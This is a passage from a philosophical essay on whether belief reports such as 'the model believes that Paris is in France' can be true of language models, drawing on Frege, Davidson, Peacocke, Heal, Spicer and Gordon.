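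Davidson has another objection, which doesn't depend on the concept of belief. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it is going the right way. That person may have no better explanation, but is still wrong. The missile moves as it does because engineers who had those desires and beliefs built it to. A belief report can therefore be useful for prediction without being true. Smolin and Wilder accept a similar limit on their own results. They found that the most capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behavior well. This was not always true of early models. But they say a sceptic could accept that finding and still deny that the models believe anything.

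An assistant differs from the missile in two ways. The missile's designers had the relevant belief, that a missile which turns towards heat will hit an aeroplane. But when an assistant finds a mistake in a program that a user wrote this morning, nobody at the company that trained it had any belief about that program. Davidson also thought that the missile lacks the rich range of behavior we expect of a thinking creature, and this is much less true of an assistant. These differences don't prove that the assistant has beliefs, but they do mean that we can't dismiss a belief report about it simply by pointing to the people who built it.

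### Surprisal is not surprise

Researchers routinely measure a model's surprisal, which rises when a text takes an unexpected turn. A model might therefore seem to pass Davidson's test, which treats surprise as evidence of having the concept of belief. But does a rise in surprisal mean that the model is surprised?

Surprisal is a number calculated from a probability. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes, the surprisal of that token in bits is

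surprisal = −log₂ *p*

A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit. A token with probability 0.02 (one in fifty) has a surprisal of log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits.

A high surprisal does not require the model to have believed something false. Suppose a text says "The capital of France is", and the next word is "still". That word may well have a low probability, because most writers would go straight on to "Paris". But it does not conflict with anything the model takes to be true about France, since the sentence can go on to say that the capital is still Paris. Surprisal depends on the wording as well as the facts, so a true statement in unusual words has a high surprisal, and a familiar falsehood can have a low one.

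A model's own output can have high surprisal too. The software that runs a model often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.02 will come up about one time in fifty. It would be strange to say that the model discovers it was mistaken whenever such a token comes up.

Even when an improbable token gives new information about the world, the number only measures how improbable the token was. A researcher can calculate it afterwards from the model's probabilities, and the model need not represent it. During training, the developers' software averages such numbers over many tokens and adjusts the network to make similar text more probable. At most, this adjustment makes the model like the person who believed that there was a coin and no longer does. Surprise in Davidson's sense also requires judging that the earlier belief was false.

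An assistant comes nearer to that judgement when it writes, "I assumed the file existed, but it doesn't," because it describes an earlier assumption as wrong. The sentence might report a belief about a belief or just be what programmers usually write at that point. We cannot tell which from the words' surprisal.

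## Frege's account of that-clauses and what it asks of the believer

Davidson's requirement was about what it takes to have a belief. Someone could arrive at a similar requirement from Frege's view that words in a that-clause refer to senses, or ways of presenting things. On that view, "Paris" in "The model believes that Paris is in France" refers to a way of presenting Paris. This doesn't imply that the model must also think about ways of presenting Paris, though something similar does follow when the report is about what a model takes other people to believe.

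### Sense and reference

Frege published the account in German in 1892, in an essay that appeared in English as *Sense and Reference* (Frege, 1948). In one of his examples, the lines *a*, *b* and *c* connect the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. All three lines cross at the same point, so "the point where *a* and *b* cross" and "the point where *b* and *c* cross" refer to the same point, but someone could understand both phrases without knowing this. Frege said that the phrases have the same referent, the point itself, but different senses. The sense of a phrase contains its way of presenting the referent.

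Frege distinguished a word's sense from the private mental picture it calls up by comparing the word's referent to the moon, seen through a telescope. The sense is like the image inside the telescope, which shows the moon from only one position but which several observers can use. The mental picture is like the image on an observer's retina, which belongs to that observer alone. Frege wanted to show that people can share senses, but his comparison is also useful because an observer sees the moon by means of the image in the telescope without having to think about that image.

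Whole sentences also have senses and referents. The sense of "Paris is in France" is the thought it expresses, by which Frege meant a content that many people can share, not an episode of thinking. Its referent is its truth value, true or false. Frege held that the referent of a sentence depends only on the referents of its parts. So replacing "morning star" with "evening star" in "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" can't turn a true sentence into a false one, because both names refer to Venus. But it does change the thought, since someone could accept one sentence and reject the other.

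The reports about Lois and Superman make that-clauses look like an exception. Frege explained them by proposing that words in a that-clause refer to the senses they ordinarily express. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different ordinary senses, so inside a that-clause they refer to different things, and swapping them can make a true report false, just as swapping "Paris" for "Lyon" can in an ordinary sentence.

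### The belief about Paris

In "Paris is in France", the word "Paris" refers to the city and expresses its ordinary sense. In report (1), "The model believes that Paris is in France", it refers to that ordinary sense instead. The word must still present its referent in some way, so it now expresses a further sense, which Frege called its indirect sense. The other words in the clause shift in the same way, and the clause as a whole refers to the thought that Paris is in France. "The model" and "believes" are outside the clause and keep their ordinary referents. So the report is true if the model stands in the relation of believing to that thought.

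An evaluator who makes this report expresses indirect senses, and so must be able to think about a thought. The model only has to grasp the thought, which consists of ordinary senses and is about a city. The model is like the observer at the telescope who sees the moon and ignores the image, while the evaluator is more like someone who describes the image.

Bice (2019), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge drawing the same distinction between the ability to think a thought and the ability to attribute it to someone, even to oneself. For Burge, indirect senses belong to the second ability.

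Report (1) can still be false on Frege's account, since a system with no way of thinking of Paris could not grasp the thought. The obstacle would be the lack of a concept of the city rather than of a concept of a concept.

Another of Frege's claims seems to bring the requirement back. He held that "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" expresses the same thought as "5 is a prime number". The longer sentence refers to a thought, so if the two express the same thought, anyone who believes that 5 is prime already believes something about a thought. The same would be true of a model that believes Paris is in France.

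Bice shows that Frege made this claim deliberately, repeating it over nearly thirty years. But Bice also argues, against many other readers, that Frege allowed one thought to be divided into parts in several ways. For Frege, "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" express the same thought, though "loves" and "is loved by" have different senses. Someone who grasps a thought under one division finds some inferences easy to see and may miss others. On this reading, a model can grasp the thought about Paris simply as a thought about Paris. Even under the longer division, the thought is about a thought and its truth, not about belief or the model, so it is still very different from "I believe that Paris is in France".

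### Reports within reports

Report (3), "The model believes that the user believes that P", has one that-clause inside another. For example, if the user has written that Lyon is the capital of France, an evaluator might report, "The model believes that the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France."

According to Frege, a word in a that-clause refers to the sense it would express if the clause stood alone. In "The user believes that Lyon is the capital of France", "Lyon" therefore refers to its ordinary sense and expresses its indirect sense. If we put "The model believes that" in front, the rule applies again. "Lyon" now refers to its indirect sense, and to do so it must express a further sense, its doubly indirect sense.

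| That-clauses around "Lyon" | What "Lyon" refers to | What "Lyon" expresses |
|---|---|---|
| None | The city | Its ordinary sense |
| One | Its ordinary sense | Its indirect sense |
| Two | Its indirect sense | Its doubly indirect sense |

That-clauses can be nested without limit. In "The reviewer doubts that the model believes that the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France", the word "Lyon" is inside three that-clauses and needs a fourth sense. If we call the ordinary sense *s*₁, the indirect sense *s*₂ and so on, then a word inside *n* that-clauses refers to *s*ₙ and expresses *s*ₙ₊₁, for any *n* ≥ 1. Every name therefore has an endless series of senses, which philosophers call Frege's hierarchy.

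In report (3), the words that give the model's belief are "The user believes that Lyon is the capital of France." On its own, this sentence expresses a thought that contains the ordinary sense of "believes" and the indirect sense of "Lyon". To grasp this thought, the model must have the concept of belief, and must be able to think about the thought that Lyon is the capital as well as think it. The evaluator, who makes the report, has to go one level higher and think about the model's thought.

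| Report | What the ascriber must grasp | What the subject must grasp |
|---|---|---|
| (1) The model believes that Paris is in France | The concept of belief, and indirect senses that present the thought about Paris | The thought about Paris, which contains only ordinary senses |
| (3) The model believes that the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France | The concept of belief, and doubly indirect senses for the words about Lyon | The concept of belief, and indirect senses that present the thought about Lyon |

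In (3), the model is itself an ascriber, so it needs the same abilities that the evaluator needed in (1). It also needs them in report (4), "The model believes that it believes that P".

### Could anyone learn such a language?

The argument so far assumes that indirect senses exist. The philosopher Michael Dummett complained that Frege had told us what an indirect sense refers to but not what it is. Many different senses could present the ordinary sense of "Lyon", including the sense of the phrase "Bob's favourite sense", if that is the one Bob likes best.

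Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, objected to the hierarchy because he thought a theory of a language should derive the truth conditions of every sentence from a finite vocabulary and a finite number of ways of combining words. Otherwise we can't explain how people with limited minds understand sentences they have never met. In Frege's system a name has infinitely many possible referents, and Davidson could find no rule for working out its referent in a complex sentence from its referent in a simpler one. The logician Alonzo Church had built formal languages on Frege's ideas, and these needed infinitely many basic expressions. Davidson concluded elsewhere that nobody could learn such a language.

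He was right that referents alone will not supply the rule, as an argument from Bice shows. "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" are both true, so for Frege they have the same referent. If the phrase "the thought that" took the referent of a sentence and returned a thought, it would have to return the same thought for both sentences. But the thought that snow is white is not the thought that grass is green.

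A rule that starts from senses avoids this difficulty, and three philosophers whom Bice discusses have proposed one. Saul Kripke's rule was that words in a that-clause refer to their senses, and he applied it once for each clause. He added that whenever speakers work out what a word refers to, they are aware of how they did so, and this way of arriving at the referent is the next sense in the series. Burge proposed that every sense has exactly one standard sense that presents it. Anyone who understands "Lyon is the capital of France" and knows how to put "that" in front of it has all they need to grasp the standard sense, and can repeat the step. Christopher Peacocke reached a similar result by identifying each concept by the rule that fixes what it refers to.

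Burge and Kripke also pointed out that quotation marks produce a hierarchy that worries nobody. We put a word in quotation marks to name it, and add a second pair to name the quotation. Once we have learned this one device, we can repeat it indefinitely.

These replies answer the charge that nobody could learn the language. *On Saying That* supports the charge by assuming that we can explain how people learn a language only if it has a finite base, but *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson never showed this.

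The replies disagree about what it takes to grasp an indirect sense, and this affects report (3). On Kripke's version, people grasp one through introspective awareness of how they pick things out. The evaluator needs this awareness in both reports, but the model needs it only in report (3). So someone who accepts Kripke's version and doubts that models can introspect has a reason to doubt (3) but not (1).

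Davidson had another complaint, which a recursive rule does not answer. He thought it incredible that words should change their meaning or reference just because they come after "said that", and called the ordinary assumption that they don't our "semantic innocence". An evaluator might write, "The model believes that Lyon is the capital of France, but it has never been the capital." Here "it" clearly refers to a city. A pronoun normally refers to whatever the earlier name referred to, but on Frege's account "Lyon" referred to a sense, so "it" would refer to a sense too. Bice, who raises this problem with a different example, modifies Frege's account so that words in a that-clause express their ordinary senses as well as their indirect ones. This repair seems sensible, and it doesn't change the table's results for the subject.

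Davidson rejected Frege's account mainly because he doubted that meanings are definite enough for words to refer to them. Learnability mattered less, since he admitted that a simplified version with only two levels could meet his formal standards. Suppose someone says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," and then explains that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that they squeeze two or three for breakfast. At some point we should stop reporting that they said there was a hippopotamus there, because by "hippopotamus" they apparently mean an orange. But Davidson, following Quine, thought that in some cases nothing decides between saying that a speaker has odd beliefs and saying that the speaker uses words oddly. Two reports that differ in meaning could then be equally correct, which would be strange if each that-clause named one particular thought.

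### "Galileo said that"

Davidson's alternative was to treat "that" as a pointing word, as in "That is white". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains the proposal using his own example, "Galileo said that the earth moves", which he split in two:

> Galileo said that. The earth moves.

The word "that" points to the ascriber's own utterance of the second sentence. Spelled out, the report is "Galileo said something that meant the same as my next utterance", followed by the utterance. Davidson called two people samesayers when their utterances mean the same, even if their words differ. In an example from *You Can Say That Again* (Lepore and Loewer 1989), Barbarella says "I am hungry" and Arabella samesays her by pointing at Barbarella and saying "She is hungry".

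This explains why swapping names for the same thing can make a true report false, without giving any word an unusual referent. The earth is the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917, so the second sentence stays true if we replace "the earth" with that description. But "that" now refers to a different utterance, one that doesn't match anything Galileo said, so the first sentence becomes false. The account needs no hierarchy and preserves semantic innocence.

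Applying it to beliefs takes some adjustment, because people never voice most of what they believe, so there may be no utterance to match. Davidson considered saying that Galileo would be speaking his mind honestly if he said something with the same content as the ascriber's next utterance. He also seems to have suggested that Galileo was in a belief state with that content. The second version suits animals and models better, because we can apply it without deciding what would count as speaking honestly. Report (1) becomes:

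> The model is in some belief state with the same content as my next utterance. Paris is in France.

For a belief report about a model to be true, the model needs a state with the right content, but the report's wording doesn't require the model to have the concept of belief. So Davidson's analysis of belief reports doesn't imply his own view that every believer has that concept.

Seymour (1994), in *Indirect Discourse and Quotation*, collects ten objections to the account. Some are about grammar. For example, French speakers use "que" where English speakers use "that", and "que" is not a pointing word. Others are about logic. From "Galileo said that the earth moves" and "The earth moves", it should follow that Galileo said something true, but once we split the report into two sentences, the conclusion no longer follows by form alone. Strictly, the report doesn't even follow from itself,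 because "that" points to a new utterance each time somebody makes the report.

Tense also causes trouble. Biro (2021) argues in *What Galileo Said* that an accurate report has to adjust the tense of the original statement, which two separate sentences cannot do. Biro's example is about speech, but evaluators' reports raise the same issue. "The model believed that the file was missing" normally means that the model took the file to be missing at the time. If we split this into "The model believed that. The file was missing", the second sentence, taken alone, puts the missing file in the past, while the model's belief put it in the present.

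The most important objection for (3) concerns reports within reports. On Davidson's account, (3) becomes "The model believes that. The user believes that. Lyon is the capital of France." The second "that" refers to the evaluator's utterance about Lyon. If it does nothing more than refer, then a belief with the same content as "The user believes that" would also have to be about that utterance. But the evaluator may have made the utterance weeks after the conversation ended, and the model has no beliefs about it.

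Burge suggested reading "that" as "that, taken in the context of this very utterance". When we match the ascriber's words to the subject's belief, we then carry over how the phrase refers to its own context, not which utterance it picks out. Seymour objects that we could then no longer replace "that" with another pointing word for the same utterance without risking a change from true to false. So the problem that Davidson wanted to remove from that-clauses comes back in the word "that". This seems to me a serious weakness in Davidson's account of (3), but not a reason to think that (1) requires more of the subject than he supposed.

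### Knowing what someone believes

Seymour also objects that, on Davidson's account, someone could fully understand "Galileo said that", and know which sounds "that" refers to, without knowing what those sounds mean. They would then understand the report without understanding what Galileo said, which is clearly not how the English sentence works.

In *Propositions and Higher-Order Attitude Attributions* (2013), Kirk Ludwig started from the principle that nobody can know that someone believes that P without knowing what that person believes. An account on which belief reports relate people to sentences seems to violate this principle, because one can know that a person accepts a sentence without knowing what the sentence means. Ludwig argued that a parallel problem arises for accounts that use propositions, which are contents that sentences can express and people can believe, such as Frege's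 thoughts.

Suppose a colleague tells an evaluator that the model believes the first proposition on a list. The evaluator hasn't seen the list, whose first proposition is that Paris is in France. The evaluator now knows, of that proposition, that the model believes it. But it would be wrong to say, "The evaluator knows that the model believes that Paris is in France." If the inner that-clause only referred to a proposition, it would be hard to see why.

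A follower of Frege can reply that the evaluator thinks of the proposition in the wrong way. Kripke had already argued that indirect senses must be revelatory, meaning that anyone who grasps one can tell from it alone which sense it presents. "That Paris is in France" meets this requirement, but "the first proposition on the list" doesn't. Burge similarly held that nobody can think an indirect sense without also thinking the corresponding ordinary sense. These requirements are reasonable, but they add to the claim that a that-clause refers to a thought, which doesn't itself explain why we have to understand the thought in order to understand the clause. Ludwig argued that those who prefer sentences to propositions can make parallel additions, and doubted that referring to propositions is what lets us use that-clauses to say what people believe.

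This makes report (3) harder to satisfy. Suppose a model's prompt includes the sentence "The user agrees with statement 7" but not the statement itself, which is that Lyon is the capital of France. The model may then believe that the user agrees with statement 7, and so have a belief about the user's belief. But it would still not believe that the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France. For that, the model has to understand what the user believes, as well as have the concept of belief.

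## Describing another's belief by reusing one's own concepts

On Frege's account, an evaluator who writes "The model believes that Paris is in France" needs a concept of a way of thinking about Paris as well as a concept of Paris itself. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a simpler account in "Entitlement, Self-Knowledge and Conceptual Redeployment" (1996). In what he called redeployment, the evaluator takes the concept of Paris they already use to think about the city and uses it again to say what the model thinks.

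Reusing one's own concepts makes belief reports easier to make. It may well change what a model needs in order to have beliefs about other people's beliefs, but it doesn't change what a model needs in order to believe that Paris is in France.

### Knowing the content of one's own beliefs

Peacocke was mainly interested in how people know their own minds. The difficulty in explaining this comes from a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance that looks and tastes like water. When Oscar, who lives on Earth, thinks that water is wet, he is thinking about water. His double on the other planet would use the same words but is thinking about the other liquid. Neither of them knows any chemistry, so what each thinks seems to depend partly on where he lives.

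If Peacocke is right, Oscar can know what he thinks without testing the liquid. When Oscar judges "I believe that water is wet", he reuses his ordinary concept of water, so his judgement is about the same substance as his belief. His double reuses a different concept, and is also right about what he believes. Pacholik-Żuromska's Polish article on Peacocke's theory of self-knowledge, *Znaczenie pojęć dla samowiedzy według Christophera Peacocke’a* (2008), reports a version of the thesis from his book *Being Known* (1999). On this version, a belief about one's own belief inherits its content from the belief it is about.

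This guarantees only that the contents match. People can still be wrong about whether they have the belief. In an example from the philosopher André Gallois, a dogmatic psychoanalyst convinces a patient that they believe their mother doesn't love them, when they don't believe this. The patient's judgement uses the ordinary concepts of a mother and of love, but there is no belief for it to match. So Peacocke also has to explain how people recognise that they believe something, which he does through an account of the concept of belief.

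In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke explained what it is to have a concept by giving conditions that a thinker must meet. For example, someone who has the concept *and* finds it compelling to infer a conjunction from its two parts, and either part from the conjunction. *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* (Speaks 2004) gives a simplified version of the conditions for the concept of belief. People who have this concept and consciously judge that P must find it compelling, because of that judgement, that they believe that P. If they judge that someone else, such as a friend, believes that P, they must take the friend to be in a state that plays the same role for the friend as their own belief that P would play for them.

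These conditions state what it takes to have the concept of belief, not what it takes to have a belief. A creature that judges that P, and never goes on to think that it believes that P, would lack the concept but could still believe that P. The conditions therefore don't require every believer to represent its own beliefs, although Pacholik-Żuromska concludes from them that anyone who believes that P knows that they believe it. Speaks reads Peacocke as explaining the concept of belief, and contrasts him with the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who explained our access to our own beliefs by the nature of belief itself.

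Peacocke also held that a mind can treat a state as a belief without thinking of it as one. Someone who draws a conclusion from a belief has to be sensitive to whether it is a belief or a guess, or they would draw conclusions from their guesses just as readily. But they don't need a further belief that the state is a belief. This agrees with Sperber's view that Mary's beliefs count as beliefs because of how her mind uses them.

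### The same concept inside and outside the that-clause

On Frege's account, "Lyon" refers to a city in most sentences but to a sense in a that-clause. If ascribers reuse their ordinary concepts, "Lyon" can refer to the city in both places. An evaluator can then write, "The model believes that Lyon is the capital of France, but it has never been the capital", and "it" refers to the city, just as "Lyon" does. This view also doesn't need an endless series of senses to handle that-clauses nested inside one another.

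Lois Lane's beliefs are harder to explain this way. She believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, yet if both names refer to the same man even in a that-clause, swapping them shouldn't change whether a report of her belief is true. A defender of redeployment can answer that the truth of a belief report also depends on which concept the ascriber reuses. "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is then false because her belief contains the concept we express with "Superman", not the one we express with "Clark Kent". This answer is reasonable, but it requires giving up Frege's principle that the truth of a sentence depends only on what its parts refer to. Evaluators who want to avoid concepts of concepts must accept that belief reports are an exception to that principle.

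### Producing an example of what someone believes

The philosopher Jane Heal suggested another way for people who attribute beliefs to use their own words. *Indexical predicates and their uses* gives the example of a speaker who says "John sang thus" while indicating someone who is singing discordantly, meaning that John sang discordantly. The word "thus" picks out a way of singing by example, and John need never have heard the other singer.

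*On Speaking Thus* (Heal, 2003) applies this to reported speech. In "Galileo said that the earth moves", Heal takes the that-clause to refer to a kind of thing, of which the ascriber's utterance of "The earth moves" is only one instance. The ascriber says, in effect, that Galileo spoke thus, and then gives an example. Davidson held instead that the word "that" refers to the ascriber's own utterance.

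Heal's account, extended to beliefs, avoids the worst problem with Davidson's, which concerned report (3), "The model believes that the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France". Davidson's account seemed to require the model to have a belief about something the evaluator said weeks after the conversation. On Heal's account, the evaluator's words about Lyon are an example of a kind, and a model can think about that kind without ever encountering the evaluator's example.

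In an earlier version of the essay, Heal (2001) explains why examples suit this purpose. Speaking is a skill, and people can often demonstrate a skill better than they can describe it. Someone may be able to whistle a tune without being able to name the notes. Similarly, an evaluator can say "Paris is in France" without a theory of what its content consists in. But Heal accepts that, if this is right, the prospects are poor for a formal theory of the meaning of speech reports, which Davidson wanted. Heal also says little about when two utterances are of the same kind, which we need to know to decide whether "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are examples of the same thing.

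Spicer, in *The Paratactic Account of propositional attitude ascription*, moves the example from speech into thought. An evaluator has the thought that Paris is in France, mentally points to its content, and judges that the model believes *that*. The evaluator can do this with a falsehood too, because someone can have the thought that Lyon is the capital of France without believing it.

Spicer presents this account as a rival to Peacocke's and argues that it better explains our everyday understanding of other minds and our judgements about which reports are correct. The two accounts are similar in that the evaluator uses an ordinary concept of Paris in both. In Peacocke's account, that concept is part of the evaluator's thought about the model, whereas in Spicer's it is part of a sample thought, and the thought about the model contains only a concept that points to the sample's content.

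Spicer's account works for report (3) because the ascriber refers to a content rather than a particular act of thinking. The evaluator refers to it through the evaluator's own thought about Lyon and the model through the model's, but both can refer to the same content. On this account, (3) requires the model to be able to pick out the contents of its own thoughts. Someone who doubts that models can do this has a reason to doubt (3), but not report (1), "The model believes that Paris is in France".

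### Imagining the world as someone else finds it

The accounts so far all require the ascriber to have the concept of belief, but the philosopher Robert Gordon suggested that even this may be unnecessary. Suppose I know that it's raining, but my friend Pierre went into a windowless library while the sun was out. I can imagine the world from Pierre's point of view and, within that imagined view, assert "It's sunny". For Gordon, to make that assertion is to attribute to Pierre the belief that it's sunny. Dokic, in *Mental Simulation and the Reification of Beliefs*, observes that Gordon often comes close to saying that one can attribute beliefs without having any psychological concepts.

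If Gordon is right, report (3) requires much less of a model than it seems to. Marks and colleagues describe networks that have learned to simulate many characters from human writing. A network that can continue a text as a mistaken user would might already be doing what Gordon describes.

Dokic objects, as several philosophers had before, that imagining the world from Pierre's position isn't yet saying anything about Pierre. The simulator also has to use the result outside the simulation, as information about the real world. A child can pretend that a banana is a telephone without thinking about pretence, but a child who says "I am holding a banana, but in the game, I am holding a telephone" has connected the game to reality. Similarly, the simulator has to think, "It's raining, but according to Pierre, it's sunny." The phrase "according to Pierre" expresses a psychological concept, so Gordon's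 view fails in its most radical form. The objection is convincing, and it also applies to the network, because writing what a mistaken user would write is different from representing that the user is mistaken.

Gordon himself thought that "according to Pierre" isn't enough for the concept of belief, because people who find out what they believe just by asking what the facts are can't yet see that their own beliefs might be wrong. He suggested that they learn this by putting one simulation inside another. I can imagine being Pierre, and then imagine how I look from his point of view: "According to Pierre, it's sunny, and according to me, it's raining." Or I can remember taking something for a rock before I found out that it was a sponge, and imagine looking back later on my present views in the same way.

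Dokic replies that this shows me only that other people think I'm wrong, not that they could be right. I can follow "According to Pierre, the square root of 4 is 3" without supposing that it could be 3. To have the concept of belief, I must understand that I could believe it's raining when it isn't, whatever anyone else thinks. Dokic argues that this requires thinking of my belief as something distinct from the weather. Then I can think, "My belief that it's raining is true, but that same belief could have been false."

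A comparison with the word "now" shows why simulation doesn't easily supply this. Whenever it is right to say "Brown is ill", it is also right to say "Brown is now ill", but the two differ in meaning inside longer sentences. "One day it will be true that Brown is ill" is about a future illness, while "One day it will be true that Brown is *now* ill" is about the present one. "According to me" works similarly. Whenever I can rightly assert that it's raining, I can rightly assert that according to me it's raining. But "It could be sunny while, according to me, it's raining" is true, and "It could be sunny while it's raining" is false, assuming sun excludes rain. Someone who treats "according to me, P" as another way of saying P will miss this difference.

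Dokic concludes that the simulation account is incomplete rather than wrong. On this view, the Sally test doesn't show whether children understand that they might be mistaken themselves, because the test is about somebody else's mistake.

How much this matters for (3) depends on what we mean by the concept of belief. If it is just the capacity to think of someone as taking something to be so, rightly or wrongly, then anyone who can think "It's raining, but according to Pierre, it's sunny" seems to have it. Dokic sets a higher standard for having the concept, similar to Davidson's requirement that a believer know that it may be wrong. But Davidson applied his requirement to everything that has beliefs.

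### Children who say "I think"

Children talk about beliefs before they reliably pass the Sally test. Diessel and Tomasello found that many of the mental-state verbs English-speaking children use at around three appear only with "I" (described in Brandt et al., 2016). A child looking for a toy might say, "I think it's in there." Brandt and colleagues cite this finding to support the idea that such phrases don't necessarily refer to mental states. The child may be using "I think" the way adults use "maybe", in which case the sentence is about where the toy is.

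In *How children approach the false belief test* (2020), Fenici goes further and argues that children under four may not understand the concept of belief at all. On this account, they can use belief reports and respond to them appropriately in particular conversations, but don't see that they can predict what someone will do from what that person believes. They learn this by talking with parents and other carers who attribute beliefs to people. In *Children's Acquisition of the Concept of Belief* (2012), Fenici had also argued that children acquire the concept only after the age of four, despite the experiments with infants.

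Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, agrees that conversation matters but argues that children have the concept of belief much earlier, and that their experience of how people talk about beliefs changes how they interpret the experimenter's question. Both accounts fit the fact that children start passing at about four, so that fact doesn't favor either one.

Even if Fenici is right, it doesn't follow that one can report a belief without having the concept of belief. A child who uses "I think" to mean "maybe" is saying something about a toy, not reporting a belief. Such children show that someone can use the words of a belief report fluently without making one. The same is true of a language model, which has learned from text in which "I think" very often just makes a claim sound less certain. So a model's saying "I think the file is missing" or "You seem to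 think the file is missing" doesn't by itself establish that it has beliefs about beliefs.

### Amy, Basil and the concept of snow

Peacocke returned to the subject in his book *Truly Understood* (2008). Suppose Amy believes that Basil believes that snow is white. According to Witmer's (2009) review of the book, Peacocke holds that Amy uses a higher-order concept, which refers to her ordinary concept of snow, as she would on Frege's account. The idea of redeployment suggests instead that she uses the ordinary concept itself.

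Peacocke then explained how Amy could acquire such a concept. He held that a concept's rule of reference, the basic condition that something must meet to fall under the concept, makes it the concept it is. For the concept *oval*, the rule is roughly that a thing must be the same shape as things of *this* sort, a sort the thinker can recognise by sight. People know such rules tacitly, meaning the rules guide how they apply their concepts even if they could never state them.

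For each concept, Peacocke proposed, there is one canonical concept that refers to it. If we write can(*F*) for the canonical concept of the concept *F*, his proposal is:

> A concept *C* falls under can(*F*) just when the basic condition for falling under *C* is the same as the basic condition for falling under *F*.

A concept falls under can(*oval*) if what it takes to fall under that concept is to be the same shape as things of this sort. Anyone who has the concept *oval* already tacitly knows this condition and can use it to form can(*oval*). They can repeat the step to form a canonical concept of can(*oval*), and so on. Peacocke called this the Leverage Account. Witmer suggests this is presumably because having the ordinary concept gives a thinker enough leverage to form all the higher ones.

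This gives a definite answer to Dummett's complaint that Frege never said what an indirect sense is. It also explains an easy inference. If Amy believes that Basil believes that snow is white, and Amy is right, then Basil believes that snow is white. The inference is hard to explain if "snow" expresses unrelated concepts in the two reports, but not if each concept determines the next.

Peacocke abandoned redeployment if the 1996 thesis was that ascribers use their ordinary concepts instead of concepts that refer to concepts. Spicer seems to have understood the thesis this way, since Spicer lists it separately from Frege's account. But according to Witmer, the 2008 account also holds that judgements about one's own thoughts inherit their contents from the ordinary concepts involved. When Oscar thinks about his belief that water is wet, his canonical concept refers to his ordinary concept of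 water, and everything that makes the ordinary concept what it is also goes into the canonical one, so he doesn't have to work out which concept he is thinking of. Witmer doesn't compare the book with the 1996 paper, but Peacocke seems to have withdrawn his claim about which concepts an ascriber uses, and kept and refined his explanation of self-knowledge.

Witmer finds the Leverage Account appealing but has two reservations. One concerns concepts that, as Peacocke admits, have no rule of reference. People can presumably think about each other's thoughts involving these concepts, but the account doesn't explain how.

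The other reservation is about what people tacitly know when they know a rule. Peacocke suggests that this knowledge needn't be about concepts. For example, someone who has the concept *oval* might only know something about shapes. But he also describes the rule as specifying what makes something the reference of the concept, and Witmer points out that knowing this looks like knowledge about a concept. If it is, the Leverage Account would be circular, because it uses Amy's knowledge of the rule to explain how she can think about her concept of snow, and that knowledge would already require her to think about the concept.

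This second reservation also bears on what a model needs in order to have beliefs. If nobody could have a concept without knowing something about it, every believer would have to represent its own concepts, even to believe that Paris is in France. That would be much stronger than Frege's requirement, but it would come from Peacocke's theory of concepts rather than the meaning of that-clauses, and believers still wouldn't need the concept of belief. Peacocke has good reason to avoid this requirement, since it is very implausible that a toddler who can tell ovals from squares knows anything about concepts.

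### What a model needs on each account

None of these accounts of belief reports changes what a model needs for report (1). Redeployment lets the evaluator do without Frege's indirect senses, but the model never needed them for this report. Frege's account doesn't imply that the model thinks about its own thoughts, so avoiding that implication is not a reason to adopt redeployment.

Report (3) is different, because there the model is an ascriber too. Whatever an account requires of ascribers, it requires of the model.

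| Account | How an ascriber thinks of the content | What the model needs for report (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | With indirect senses, which refer to ordinary senses | The concept of belief, and indirect senses for the thought about Lyon |
| Peacocke, 1996 | With ordinary concepts, used again | The concept of belief, and ordinary concepts such as those of Lyon and a capital |
| Heal, extended to beliefs | By producing an example of it | The concept of belief, and the ability to refer to a kind by means of an example |
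| Spicer | By pointing to the content of a thought of one's own | The concept of belief, and the ability to point to the contents of its own thoughts |
| Peacocke, 2008 | With canonical concepts, which refer to ordinary concepts | The concept of belief, and canonical concepts formed from its ordinary ones |
| Gordon | By imagining the world as the other person finds it | The ability to imagine the world as the user finds it |

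On Peacocke's earlier view, then, redeployment lowers the requirement for (3) from concepts of concepts to the concept of belief plus ordinary concepts. His later view requires concepts of concepts again, but a model that has the ordinary ones would already have most of what it needs to form them. Still, a model could have a concept of Lyon without ever forming the canonical concept of that concept, just as someone can know the rules of chess without ever having thought about what makes a game chess.

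The same holds for report (4), "The model believes that it believes that P", except that the model must also think of itself as itself, which redeployment doesn't help with. If the model believes that P and reuses the same concepts to judge that it believes that P, redeployment ensures that the judgement has the right content. But it doesn't ensure that the model believes that P, as the psychoanalyst's patient shows.

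The accounts disagree more about the concept of belief than about that-clauses. On Peacocke's conditions, anyone who has the concept must be disposed to attribute beliefs to themselves when they consciously judge something. So a model that could never satisfy (4) couldn't satisfy (3) either. Someone who thinks that models never consciously judge anything must say either that models lack the concept or that another kind of judgement is enough. If we accept "according to Pierre" as enough, a model could keep track of what users believe without ever thinking about its own beliefs as beliefs. An evaluator who makes report (3) should therefore say what the model can do with the user's belief, such as predict the user's mistakes, because the word "believes" doesn't specify this.

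Redeployment also does not affect Davidson's argument, because it depends on a theory of what it takes to have beliefs, not on the meaning of that-clauses. Someone could accept redeployment and still agree with Davidson that report (1) is false of any model that lacks the concept of belief.

### Whose concepts are they?

Oscar can reuse the wrong concept of water when he reports someone else's belief, but not when he reports his own, because he has only one concept of water. Suppose he hears about his double on the distant planet and says, "He believes that water is wet." The report is false because his double has never come across water and has no beliefs about it, although the double would sincerely say "Water is wet" and behaves exactly as Oscar does.

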